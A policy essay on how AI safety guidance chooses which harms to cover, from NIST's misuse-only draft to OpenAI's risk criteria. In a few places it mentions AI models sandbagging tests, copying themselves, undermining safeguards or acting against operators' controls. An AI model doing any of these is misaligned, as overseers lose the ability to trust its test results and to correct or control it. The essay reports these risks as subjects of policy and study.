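Still, the prediction is plausible. AI 800-1 gives a safety team with a fixed budget seven objectives and detailed practices for dealing with misuse, but only refers the team to other documents for bias. The omission would matter less if those documents were equally detailed.

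The Generative AI Profile did cover bias. NIST announced the final version on 26 July 2024, the same day as the misuse draft, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). In *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (September 2024), Serena Oduro, a policy analyst at Data & Society, noted that the profile named "harmful bias and homogenization" as one of twelve risks and recommended continuous monitoring for effects on particular groups.

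But Oduro also found that NIST had made the profile's recommended actions on bias less specific than in its earlier draft, including those on involving affected people and evaluating discrimination. The institute could truthfully say that other guidance covered bias, but NIST had just weakened that guidance. Oduro concluded that bias affects every other harm and does not belong in "a separate bucket".

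### The case for a narrow document

Whether harm is intended affects how developers test for it. To test for misuse, a red team imitates an attacker, and developers judge the result partly by whether the team had an attacker's skills, time and resources. When a recruitment tool marks down women's applications without anyone intending it, a red team has no attacker to imitate. The developer would instead compare results across many ordinary applications, and might need to find out how employers use the scores.

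CDT and Data & Society accepted that different risks need different tests and safeguards "to an extent". They also thought tests of a foundation model are often poor predictors of harm from finished products. If so, guidance on unintended bias needs to reach the companies that build and use those products, and a document aimed mainly at the model's original developer may be the wrong place for it. NIST could have put both kinds of test in one document, but it would have had to write much of the material on bias separately.

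In their submission, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and three other GovAI researchers took the focus on misuse as given. They were more concerned that the guidance be proportionate, and wanted NIST to tell developers which practices to prioritise. To clarify which models the guidance covered, they suggested that NIST could state that it excludes image-only models and consider extending it to specialised biological design tools.

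Their suggestion about image-only models is hard to reconcile with the list of harms, because image generators are an obvious source of non-consensual intimate imagery. The developer of such a generator could have disregarded guidance that names the harm its product is most likely to cause. The institute had already conceded in a note that some image generators were outside its scope.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of highly advanced AI. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it acknowledged the draft's focus on misuse and asked for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. CDT and Data & Society could have made a similar request for a companion document on discrimination, but they would probably have found it inadequate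 because they thought the draft's mistake was to treat harms separately.

Business groups wanted the document to cover more companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the draft put unrealistic responsibilities on foundation-model developers and neglected everyone else involved. It supported this argument with an earlier NIST statement that AI risks "should not be considered in isolation", which CDT and Data & Society might have used to argue for covering more harms. The Chamber favoured a "narrowly tailored" approach to risk and never mentioned bias.

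Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, a trade association for the software and information industry, likewise asked the institute to cover more of the supply chain. They and the Chamber also wanted it to use marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) come closer to a principle for sorting harms. They recommend distinguishing predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. Most discrimination would presumably depend on context and need different practices, but the distinction does not settle whether those practices belong in a separate document.

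None of this directly defends leaving bias out. The Chamber did not address the question, and Schuett and colleagues and MIRI mainly accepted the institute's choice of subject. The best case for a narrow document must rely on the differences between the tests and on the institute's brief statement that other guidance covered the rest.

A more precise title for the draft guidance might have avoided some of the argument. GovAI's August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* uses "extreme misuse" for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks by non-state actors. That phrase would not lead readers to expect a chapter on discrimination. But the US institute could not easily have used it, because its list also included intimate imagery.

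### What the institute changed

The institute released a revised draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. It removed the sentence its critics had objected to, which named bias, discrimination and hallucination as exclusions, and wrote only that the document does not address all important risks. The policy stayed the same, because the institute's definition still required deliberate misuse and it had not added any of the three to its examples.

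The institute did change its examples of misuse in other ways. It dropped "deception and obfuscation" and made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material examples of a wider category, "harmful or dangerous content". That category could include abuse of a minority written by a model, though the institute did not mention it. But dropping "deception and obfuscation" removed the example closest to disinformation, which CDT and Data & Society wanted the guidance to cover more fully.

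They had also made several requests that did not depend on the list of harms, and the institute treated those rather better:

| Request from CDT and Data & Society | Main text of the January 2025 draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover bias, discrimination and hallucination | Adds none of them | Refused |
| Consult advocacy groups and likely targets throughout a model's life | Recommends using experts, real data and case studies, but not consulting affected groups during development | Mostly refused |
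| Include a wider range of people in red teams | Adds "diversity of perspectives" and relevant expertise as criteria for choosing a team | Partly met |
| Test models in realistic settings | Adds tests of the model inside a finished product | Met |
| Tell other companies how fragile safeguards are | Adds advice for the supply chain and a warning that safeguards are often brittle | Partly met |
| Explain the uncertainty in test results | Asks developers to document uncertainties and limitations | Largely met |
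| Give clearer guidance on how much risk is acceptable | Drops the advice to set a risk threshold for each threat, and refers to each organisation's own risk tolerance | Refused |

"Diversity of perspectives" could mean bringing in advocates for abuse victims, or merely engineers from several companies. The institute also recommended a formal process for handling concerns from the public, whereas the earlier draft had mentioned only employees and contractors. This gives affected people a way to complain after a release, but no say in which threats a developer looks for.

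The institute did not explain in its announcement why it refused to widen the list. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists five main changes: more detail on evaluations, new appendices on cyber and on chemical and biological misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, better provision for open models, and advice for the rest of the supply chain. It does not mention bias or affected groups.

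The Chamber and SIIA had requested two of these changes. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, also reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. CDT and Data & Society had also asked for more help for companies further down the supply chain, so the changes were not simply a win for industry. The institute seems to have been fairly open to suggestions from any group about how developers should handle the harms it had chosen, but much less open to adding harms.

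The institute's legal and political instructions probably mattered as well. The introduction to its revised draft referred to harm "to public safety or national security", where the earlier version had referred only to harm. The institute also cited an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security, which had directed it to write guidance for developers. Guidance written under that memorandum was unlikely to add material on discrimination.

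### What became of AI 800-1

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the revised draft came out. The draft's official notice, reproduced in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), had described it as a response to that order. NIST still accepted comments until 15 March, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) are dated 14 March.

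In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1 or announced that it was withdrawing the draft. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as active in August 2025, and TrustThink's catalogue entry, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), lists it as a draft. Both sources are weak, and neither shows that anyone was still working on the guide.

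In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

That month the centre and two security agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents do not act as intended or authorised, a subject the 2024 draft had excluded. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices and defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. In November, NIST's *Workshop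 on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise distinguished between harms arising from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

MIRI thus got some of the separate guidance on accidents that it had requested two years earlier. The new guidance does much less for CDT and Data & Society. If a recruitment tool ranks applicants as its operator instructed but marks down women because of an unintended bias, no one has misused it and it has not caused a control incident.

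## What counts as AI safety: civil-society statements and other consultations

The argument over NIST's misuse guidance was part of a longer dispute about what "AI safety" should cover. Since 2023, many civil-society groups have told governments that they focus too much on disasters AI might cause and too little on harms it already causes. The groups give different reasons, which have different consequences for a developer's risk list.

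### Three claims about present and future harms

One claim is that present harms matter more than future ones. If so, a company that has ten people testing for bioweapons and none testing for discrimination should probably move some of them to discrimination. Another claim is that present and future harms are the same problem at different stages. Society would then need the same audits, liability rules and regulators for a biased benefits system today as for a more dangerous system later, so work on present harms would also prepare for future ones. A more modest claim is that both kinds of harm need managing. A person can accept this and still think bioweapons matter most.

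The claims also need different evidence. Showing that present harms matter more requires weighing well-documented damage against the size and probability of a disaster that has not happened, which nobody can estimate well. Whether present and future harms are the same problem depends on the risk. A law that gives outside auditors access to models would help them look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, but a bias audit would not reveal that a model behaves well only during tests. The claim that both kinds of harm need managing is the easiest to defend, but it leaves open who should manage each and whether both belong in a frontier safety framework.

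### The summit communiqué of November 2023

The British government held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, largely because of worries about frontier models. Twelve civil-society participants responded with a *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which CDT published. Seven of the signatories were organisations, including CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and five were individuals, including the researchers Alondra Nelson and Deborah Raji. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, also signed, so the text was acceptable to at least one group that works on extreme risks.

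The signatories named harms including software that affects workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions about social benefits, and the use of biometrics in migration, security and education. They also listed discrimination, privacy and security lapses, competition problems and "informational harms". They asked governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones. The new laws would require independent testing throughout a system's life, make companies legally liable, give people routes to redress, and let regulators impose sanctions. The signatories wanted researchers to study AI where people use it as well as in laboratories, and research that informs policy to be independent of the industry.

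The signatories mainly argued that present and future harms are the same problem at different stages. They called action on today's harms "the critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones, and they wanted regulation to cover "the full range of risks", both present and future. They urged governments to give priority to well-established harms because a decade of evidence and many of the tools to address them already existed, but they did not argue that a catastrophe would matter less.

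The argument that regulating narrower AI systems lays the groundwork for regulating frontier models is strongest for legal powers. A regulator that cannot make a company hand over documents about a benefits algorithm probably cannot make it hand over documents about a frontier model either. But most of the communiqué's examples involve narrower systems such as workplace software and biometric checks. They are good evidence for regulating AI widely, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic should add to a safety framework.

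The signatories addressed governments in general, so no particular official had to answer them. They admitted that they could not speak for all of civil society, because the organisers had invited only a small part of it, and asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

### The letter to Secretary Raimondo

On 18 March 2024, 21 organisations wrote to Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department included NIST and the new AI Safety Institute. Of these, only CDT and the AI Now Institute had also signed the communiqué as organisations. The others included labour groups such as the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the Communications Workers of America, and consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. Data & Society, which headed the list, described the letter as a response to some people in industry and government focusing on "speculative 'existential' risks".

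The letter, *Ensuring "AI safety" into the future* (2024), which CDT also published, gives a fuller list of harms than the communiqué. The signatories named damage to workers' jobs and opportunities, heavy use of water and energy, racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, civil rights abuses in policing, and military uses that may undermine human rights. Some of the evidence they cited concerned foundation models directly. One study found that language models repeated discredited racial beliefs about medicine, and another estimated the carbon footprint of training a language model.

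All three claims appear in the letter. The signatories accepted that novel risks deserve "some attention", so they thought both kinds of harm needed managing. They treated present and future harms as one problem, describing testing, impact assessment and remedies as useful against every kind of algorithmic harm, including a future AI system that hijacks critical infrastructure. They also said work on novel risks should not take away from work on existing harms, a concrete concern because NIST faced budget cuts and might have to choose its immediate priorities.

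Another of the signatories' arguments for prioritizing present harms was that the evidence for existential risk was "in many ways speculative". They cited the House science committee's complaint that research on AI ending the world was often self-referential and lacked proper expert criticism. That was a reasonable worry about a young field, but acting mainly on demonstrated harm works better for harms that recur, such as wrongful arrests, than for a disaster that might happen only once. The signatories' own example of a novel threat has also looked less remote since OpenAI's cybersecurity alarm over Astra in August 2026.

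The signatories wanted NIST to have enough staff for all its duties, not only its work on novel risks, and to study how AI systems interact with people and institutions. They also asked that the Safety Institute's remit include ordinary automated decision systems. They copied the letter to five officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director.

Whether or not the department replied, its later documents amounted to a partial refusal. NIST covered bias in its Generative AI Profile, but the institute left it out of its misuse guidance.

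### Two consultations and what they kept

The effect of a consultation is easier to trace, because a consultation produces a final text. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of Raimondo's department, asked the public about open foundation models. It received 332 comments and based its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), largely on these and on meetings with interested groups.

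NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* covers a broad list of risks, with societal risks and wellbeing as a separate category alongside public safety, competition and geopolitics. The list includes child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery, political deepfakes, disinformation, misinformation and discrimination. For each, NTIA considered the marginal risk of open models compared with both closed models and older technology.

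NTIA concluded that open models had increased the risk from sexual abuse imagery, because people can cheaply adapt them to make large amounts of it. It was less sure that they had increased the risk from political deepfakes, which closed models can also make. It reported mixed assessments of disinformation, since some researchers think that distributing false content is harder than producing it. On discrimination, it warned that later developers can remove a model's protections against bias and use it in lending or health care with little oversight, but noted that federal civil rights law would still apply to companies that did this.

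NTIA took its definition of marginal risk from a source that covered only "intentional misuse", yet it also discussed hallucination and unintended bias. The executive order's definition covered models with at least ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The open image generators behind much of the abuse were far smaller, but NTIA included them by extrapolation. The Safety Institute excluded bias while working under the same executive order, so the order left officials more freedom in choosing which risks to list than the misuse draft alone would suggest.

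But NTIA's choice of which risks to include had few consequences. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. A frontier safety framework has to be more selective than NTIA's report because it may stop a release.

The Open Technology Institute, which had signed the Raimondo letter, welcomed the report's "broad approach" in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024). Its praise was mainly for NTIA's account of the benefits of open models. Groups that value open models may also fear that a long list of harms will become a reason to restrict those models, which complicates the view that civil society simply wants more harms on the list.

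The White House held a far larger consultation in early 2025, under President Trump, to prepare a national AI Action Plan, and published 10,068 responses that April. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (*The People Have Spoken*, 2025) used a language model to sort them, and attributed 9,318 to civil society, 249 to smaller technology companies and 16 to large ones. They discarded the remaining 485 as vague, unserious or off-topic.

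The figure of 9,318 is weak evidence about organised civil society, because Carvão and colleagues put private individuals, governments, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase in the same group. Of the 45 submissions they read closely, 11 came from universities, think tanks, professional bodies and advocacy groups. Those 11 are better evidence of what such organisations wanted, though Carvão and colleagues picked them and they may not be typical.

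Among the 11, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. The EFF wanted the government to consult the public before buying AI systems for uses such as policing. A group at Harvard Kennedy School warned that AI could manipulate voters. Many individuals objected to generative AI altogether and complained of stolen creative work, lost jobs and environmental damage.

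Carvão and colleagues also found that companies rarely mentioned discrimination or equity. That fits the narrowness of their safety frameworks, but it isn't strong evidence of what the companies believed. The companies were writing to an administration that had said it wanted to remove barriers to American AI leadership, and a lobbyist would have had good reason to leave those topics out.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, kept labour effects as a subject for federal research and called for tests of frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, one of the documents the Safety Institute had referred developers to for help with bias. This went against civil-society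 groups' requests for stronger protection against discrimination.

Deborah Raji, a critic of the 2023 summit who had signed the communiqué, had a more direct role in California, where she co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The working group's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, well known for warning about catastrophic risk. According to the Governor of California (2025), the final report took account of public comments on a March draft. Its recommendations covered evidence, transparency and the right level of regulation, so the working group advised as much on how to govern frontier models as on which harms to list.

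### Groups that want to stop frontier development

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). This put rights groups in an awkward position, because many had spent years warning that companies used talk of catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms.

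Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that had signed the Raimondo letter, concluded that the danger of AI was real even if AI companies were untrustworthy. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, described unregulated AI as a threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". Greer wanted strict regulation to address existing and future harm without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies.

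Other civil-society organisations went further on 29 September, demanding an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. More than 60 organisations and experts signed the statement, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories work on digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment, among other causes.

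They listed a possible existential threat to humanity alongside fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth and power. This is a clear example of the argument that both kinds of harm need managing. The conditions for lifting the moratorium also cover both. Companies would have to carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, with criminal liability for executives, and independent assessors would have to certify that models could be contained and shut down. Governments would ban uncontrollable capabilities, including self-improvement that could escape human control.

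A moratorium would directly slow the arrival of more dangerous models, but it would do much less about a biased recruitment tool built on older technology, or about fraudsters who have already downloaded an open model. The due diligence rules would help more with those harms, and a government could introduce them without a moratorium. Still, the statement shows that a group can keep discrimination or surveillance among its main causes and also want a stronger response to catastrophic risk than any company's framework provides.

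The Future of Life Institute is best known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI, but it also helped to organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which addresses a broader list of concerns. The declaration followed a meeting in New Orleans in January. It opens with human control, and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also covers monopolies, child protection, emotional manipulation, privacy and legal liability.

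PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign mainly about catastrophic risk, are listed as supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. So are three signatories of the Raimondo letter: the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Public Citizen and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. These groups may not agree with every line, since signing requires agreement only with the "spirit" of the principles.

None of the principles mentions discrimination or environmental damage, which were central to the Raimondo letter. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the coalition included progressives, unions, faith groups and the conservative Steve Bannon. Coalition members could perhaps agree more easily on protecting children than on racial bias or climate change.

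The Future of Life Institute has supported some of the missing causes elsewhere. By May 2026, the two camps of 2023 had begun to sign each other's letters. That month, the institute signed one asking Congress to protect workers, including from discrimination, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

Some groups do not fit into either camp. In July 2026, the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* and the Global South Alliance called for AI governance led by the Global South and based on development, human rights and environmental limits. The two groups are as concerned with who gets to shape and benefit from AI as with which harms should take priority.

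### The human rights letter and three others

In the October 2026 letter from MAP-AI, the Global Network Initiative's joint project, signatories welcomed the warnings from company leaders and employees but said these should "reinforce, rather than displace" concern about harms that others had documented for years. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Centering human rights in AI governance* lists these harms as discriminatory outputs, the exploitation of data workers, environmental damage, surveillance and unlawful military uses. Like the moratorium's supporters, the signatories think both kinds of harm need managing.

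The moratorium statement and the MAP-AI signatories disagree sharply about how to govern AI. The moratorium statement demands an immediate halt and a binding international agreement. The MAP-AI signatories warn against letting urgency get in the way of open and democratic lawmaking. They prefer several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator, and ask companies to follow existing standards, such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

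Pielemeier compared the MAP-AI letter with three others:

| Open letter (2026) | Signatories | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Competition between companies and countries, and the need for the US government to buy time |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil-society representatives | Conditions for credible outside evaluation |
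| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | 141 academics, civil-society leaders, company staff and officials | Independent evaluation with results that countries can compare |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | 84 academics, civil-society organisations and technical experts | Human rights law, inclusion and existing inequalities |

Pielemeier found that their concerns had converged. All four letters respond at least partly to the speed of AI development and call for independent oversight, and three call for shared standards. But few people had signed more than one letter, and the priorities differed. The company employees were most concerned about a race that makes safety harder, while the MAP-AI signatories stressed that this race worsens inequality and outpaces regulators.

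The small overlap is weaker evidence of division than it looks, because *Pacing the Frontier* was a letter from company employees, which a rights group could hardly have signed, and MAP-AI drew mostly on people outside the West. The agreement on oversight is also fairly limited. An independent evaluator might satisfy all four groups while testing only for cyberattacks and bioweapons. Pielemeier's comparison also left out the moratorium statement and the Pro-Human Declaration, which would have made the disagreement about remedies more obvious.

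Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, have made a proposal that both sides might accept. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) calls for independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds before release. It also asks the UN for a common safety baseline, grounded in human rights law and drawing on existing texts, including the companies' Seoul commitments. The thresholds would measure what a system can do. Discrimination depends heavily on how people use a system, so the human rights baseline would probably have to cover it.

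## The tests a harm must pass to be tracked

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora's proposal for agreed thresholds does not specify which risks should have a threshold. OpenAI has published five criteria for making that choice. Since April 2025, it has tracked an ability under its Preparedness Framework only if the resulting risk meets all five.

### OpenAI's five criteria

In OpenAI's terms, a risk must be:

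1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm that reaches OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without access to frontier AI. The comparison includes the scale of the harm, the kind of person who could cause it, and the cost.
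5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or cannot escape them because no feasible remedy exists.

A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals would meet the fifth criterion because patients suffer immediately, even if engineers restore the systems within a week. An engineered virus might take months to spread, but it would also qualify if nobody had a way to stop it.

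OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes risks that meet its criteria as a priority to prepare for in advance. That aim explains the last two criteria, that a risk be new and that its harm be immediate or irreversible. People already have experience with old harms, and they can often correct slow, reversible ones after noticing them. With a new harm that happens at once, they have neither the experience nor the time to respond, so the safeguards have to be ready beforehand.

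OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria. It also created a lower tier of "research categories" for abilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. These categories are acting over long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and copying itself, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests for them, but has set no capability thresholds. The same revision dropped persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided AI safety and security experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories.

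The criteria still seem to be in force, though perhaps not for long. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes as bringing together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and does not mention adding societal harms. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September and does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

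### How much damage counts as severe

OpenAI uses a much lower bar in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

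Anthropic and Google do not give figures. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" harm from a lower level, "significant" harm.

| Document | What counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
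| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with "significant" harm as a lower level for some risks |

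If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's financial threshold in the Preparedness Framework is 200 times the figure in its legal framework. An attack that killed 900 people and injured nobody else would be one of the worst in modern history but would not meet the casualty threshold of "thousands".

OpenAI sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic likewise wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. This concern is sensible because a safety team can always find another bias test to run, and each one is easier to finish than an investigation into whether a model could help someone start a pandemic. If both kinds of work share one list, the team may spend too much of its time on the easier tests.

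Both of OpenAI's thresholds seem to cover only physical harm and financial loss. A government could use a model to read every citizen's messages without killing anyone or causing measurable economic loss. "Grave injury" might include psychological trauma, such as that suffered by victims of fake intimate images, but OpenAI does not define the term.

Anthropic's wording is more flexible. Mass unemployment or the collapse of a country's courts could "destabilise global systems" without causing physical destruction. Anthropic already tracks AI that could automate research, partly because such AI could disrupt the global balance of power, which would be a harm to the structure of society. But with wording this flexible, outsiders cannot tell when a harm qualifies, so they cannot easily show that Anthropic has left one out by mistake.

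Google's two levels offer a practical way to include smaller harms. Google sets a lower threshold for models that could help with a chemical or biological attack causing significant but not severe harm, and it applies safeguards proportionately. So far it uses the lower level only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control, though it says it may add other risks. The same approach would allow a "significant" level for fraud, for example.

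### Many small losses

The single-incident condition in OpenAI's legal framework can exclude a large harm. Suppose that criminals use a model to imitate relatives' voices on the telephone, and that a million people lose $2,000 each. (These numbers are invented.) The total loss is $2 billion, twice the framework's financial threshold, but each call is a separate incident that falls far below it. A hacker who stole $1.1 billion from one bank would meet the threshold, even though the total loss would be little more than half as large and the bank could probably bear it better than a million households could bear theirs.

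Much depends on what counts as an incident. A regulator might treat the whole campaign as a single incident if one gang made all the calls with one automated system, but that would be harder to argue if a thousand gangs copied the method, even though the victims would lose the same amount. OpenAI's definition also uses the word "including", so the figures do not strictly rule out other severe harms.

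The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident condition, so all the losses could count together. But $2 billion in losses is only 1 per cent of $200 billion. To reach $200 billion, the fraud would need 100 million victims losing $2,000 each.

There is good reason not to add up every loss, because almost any popular product would then cross a threshold of $1 billion a year. A service with a billion users would reach it by costing each user an average of one dollar, perhaps through a wrong answer about a train time. It is also harder for investigators to work out how much of a year's fraud a model caused than to trace one attack to it. If fraudsters would have taken $1.2 billion of the hypothetical $2 billion with older methods, the model added $800 million, but nobody would know the $1.2 billion figure precisely.

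These difficulties justify a higher bar for accumulated harm and a serious attempt to estimate what would have happened without AI, but not ignoring the total. For example, a company could set a yearly figure for additional losses from one type of misuse and review its safeguards when its best estimate exceeded that figure.

### Eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge

The deaths in a recent case fell far below either of OpenAI's thresholds. In Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a shooter aged 18 killed eight people in February 2026. Six of the victims were at a secondary school. Months earlier, the shooter had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. By late November, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the provincial government, according to CIVICUS LENS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with Caio Machado of The Future Society.

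The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police. OpenAI says its systems flagged the shooter's account and staff reviewed and banned it. The plaintiffs allege that some staff recommended telling the Canadian police and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time, but that it would report the same activity under its revised criteria. It identified the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

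Seven shootings of this size would kill more than 50 people, but they would be seven separate incidents. Mass shootings are also not net new, since people commit them without AI. They do meet the fifth criterion, because the deaths are immediate and irreversible.

In addition, the plaintiffs' main complaint is about what the company did with information about a user, which a test of the model would probably have missed. Engineers could have fully measured ChatGPT's knowledge of guns before release without learning whether managers would call the police months later. The case therefore gives little support for adding mass shootings to the tracked categories and more for an outside check on decisions about referrals. Machado points out that no independent body can review those decisions under OpenAI's voluntary pledge.

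The severity bar still matters here because a company that reserves its most formal process for thousands of deaths has to handle eight deaths through another process. The lawsuits are partly about how well OpenAI's other process worked. Machado also warns that a broad duty to report could send ambiguous cases to the police, including people writing fiction. Raising or lowering the severity bar would not settle when a company should refer a case to the police.

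### Sixteen risks against five criteria

OpenAI has not published a comparison of its criteria with the Partnership on AI's sixteen risks, so the second and third columns below are judgements based on the wording of the criteria. In several cases, the opposite judgement would also be reasonable. The last column shows whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic tracks the risk in its main safety framework.

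| Risk | Criterion it probably fails | Reason | Tracked in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious activities, such as bioweapons | None | Could enable a novice to cause mass deaths | Yes, by all three |
| Automated crime, such as cyberattacks | None, for the worst attacks | Could disable critical systems | Yes, by OpenAI and Google |
| Impersonation or fraud | Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe losses build up over many cases | No |
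| Disinformation | Measurable; instantaneous or irremediable | Tests of text say little about its spread or effect | Partly, under Google's manipulation category |
| Non-consensual imagery | Severe | Grave for victims, but hard to count in deaths or dollars | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Net new; instantaneous or irremediable | Biased automated decisions predate 2021, and harm accumulates | No |
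| Toxicity and hate speech | Severe; net new | People already produce it in bulk | No |
| Labour impacts | Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually gradual, and governments can respond | No |
| Treatment of data workers | Plausible; measurable | The harm does not come from the model's abilities | No |
| Environmental impacts | Plausible; measurable | The same, though electricity use is easy to meter | No |
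| Automated surveillance | Measurable; severe | Depends on who uses it, and lost liberty has no unit | No |
| Data privacy | Severe | Most breaches fall far below the bar | No |
| Hallucination | Severe | No clear route to thousands of deaths | No |
| Poor robustness | Plausible | Has no pathway to severe harm of its own | Only as a weakness in safeguards |
| Data and model vulnerabilities | Plausible | The same | Only as a weakness in safeguards |
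| Over-reliance on a model | Measurable; instantaneous or irremediable | Develops over months of use | No |

Of the Partnership's sixteen harms, only bioweapons and the worst cyberattacks pass, and they match two of OpenAI's three tracked categories. The third, AI self-improvement, is not among the sixteen. OpenAI had a list before it published the criteria, but it then removed persuasion and moved nuclear risk to the research tier, so it didn't simply choose criteria to fit the existing list.

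On these judgements, fraud and labour impacts would qualify if OpenAI dropped only the fifth criterion and counted accumulated losses and lost wages as economic damage. Lowering the severity bar to $1 billion would probably admit very large data breaches and little else. People who want a particular harm on the list therefore need to argue against the criterion that keeps it off. A union could accept OpenAI's severity bar and focus on speed, but that would not help a group that works on intimate imagery.

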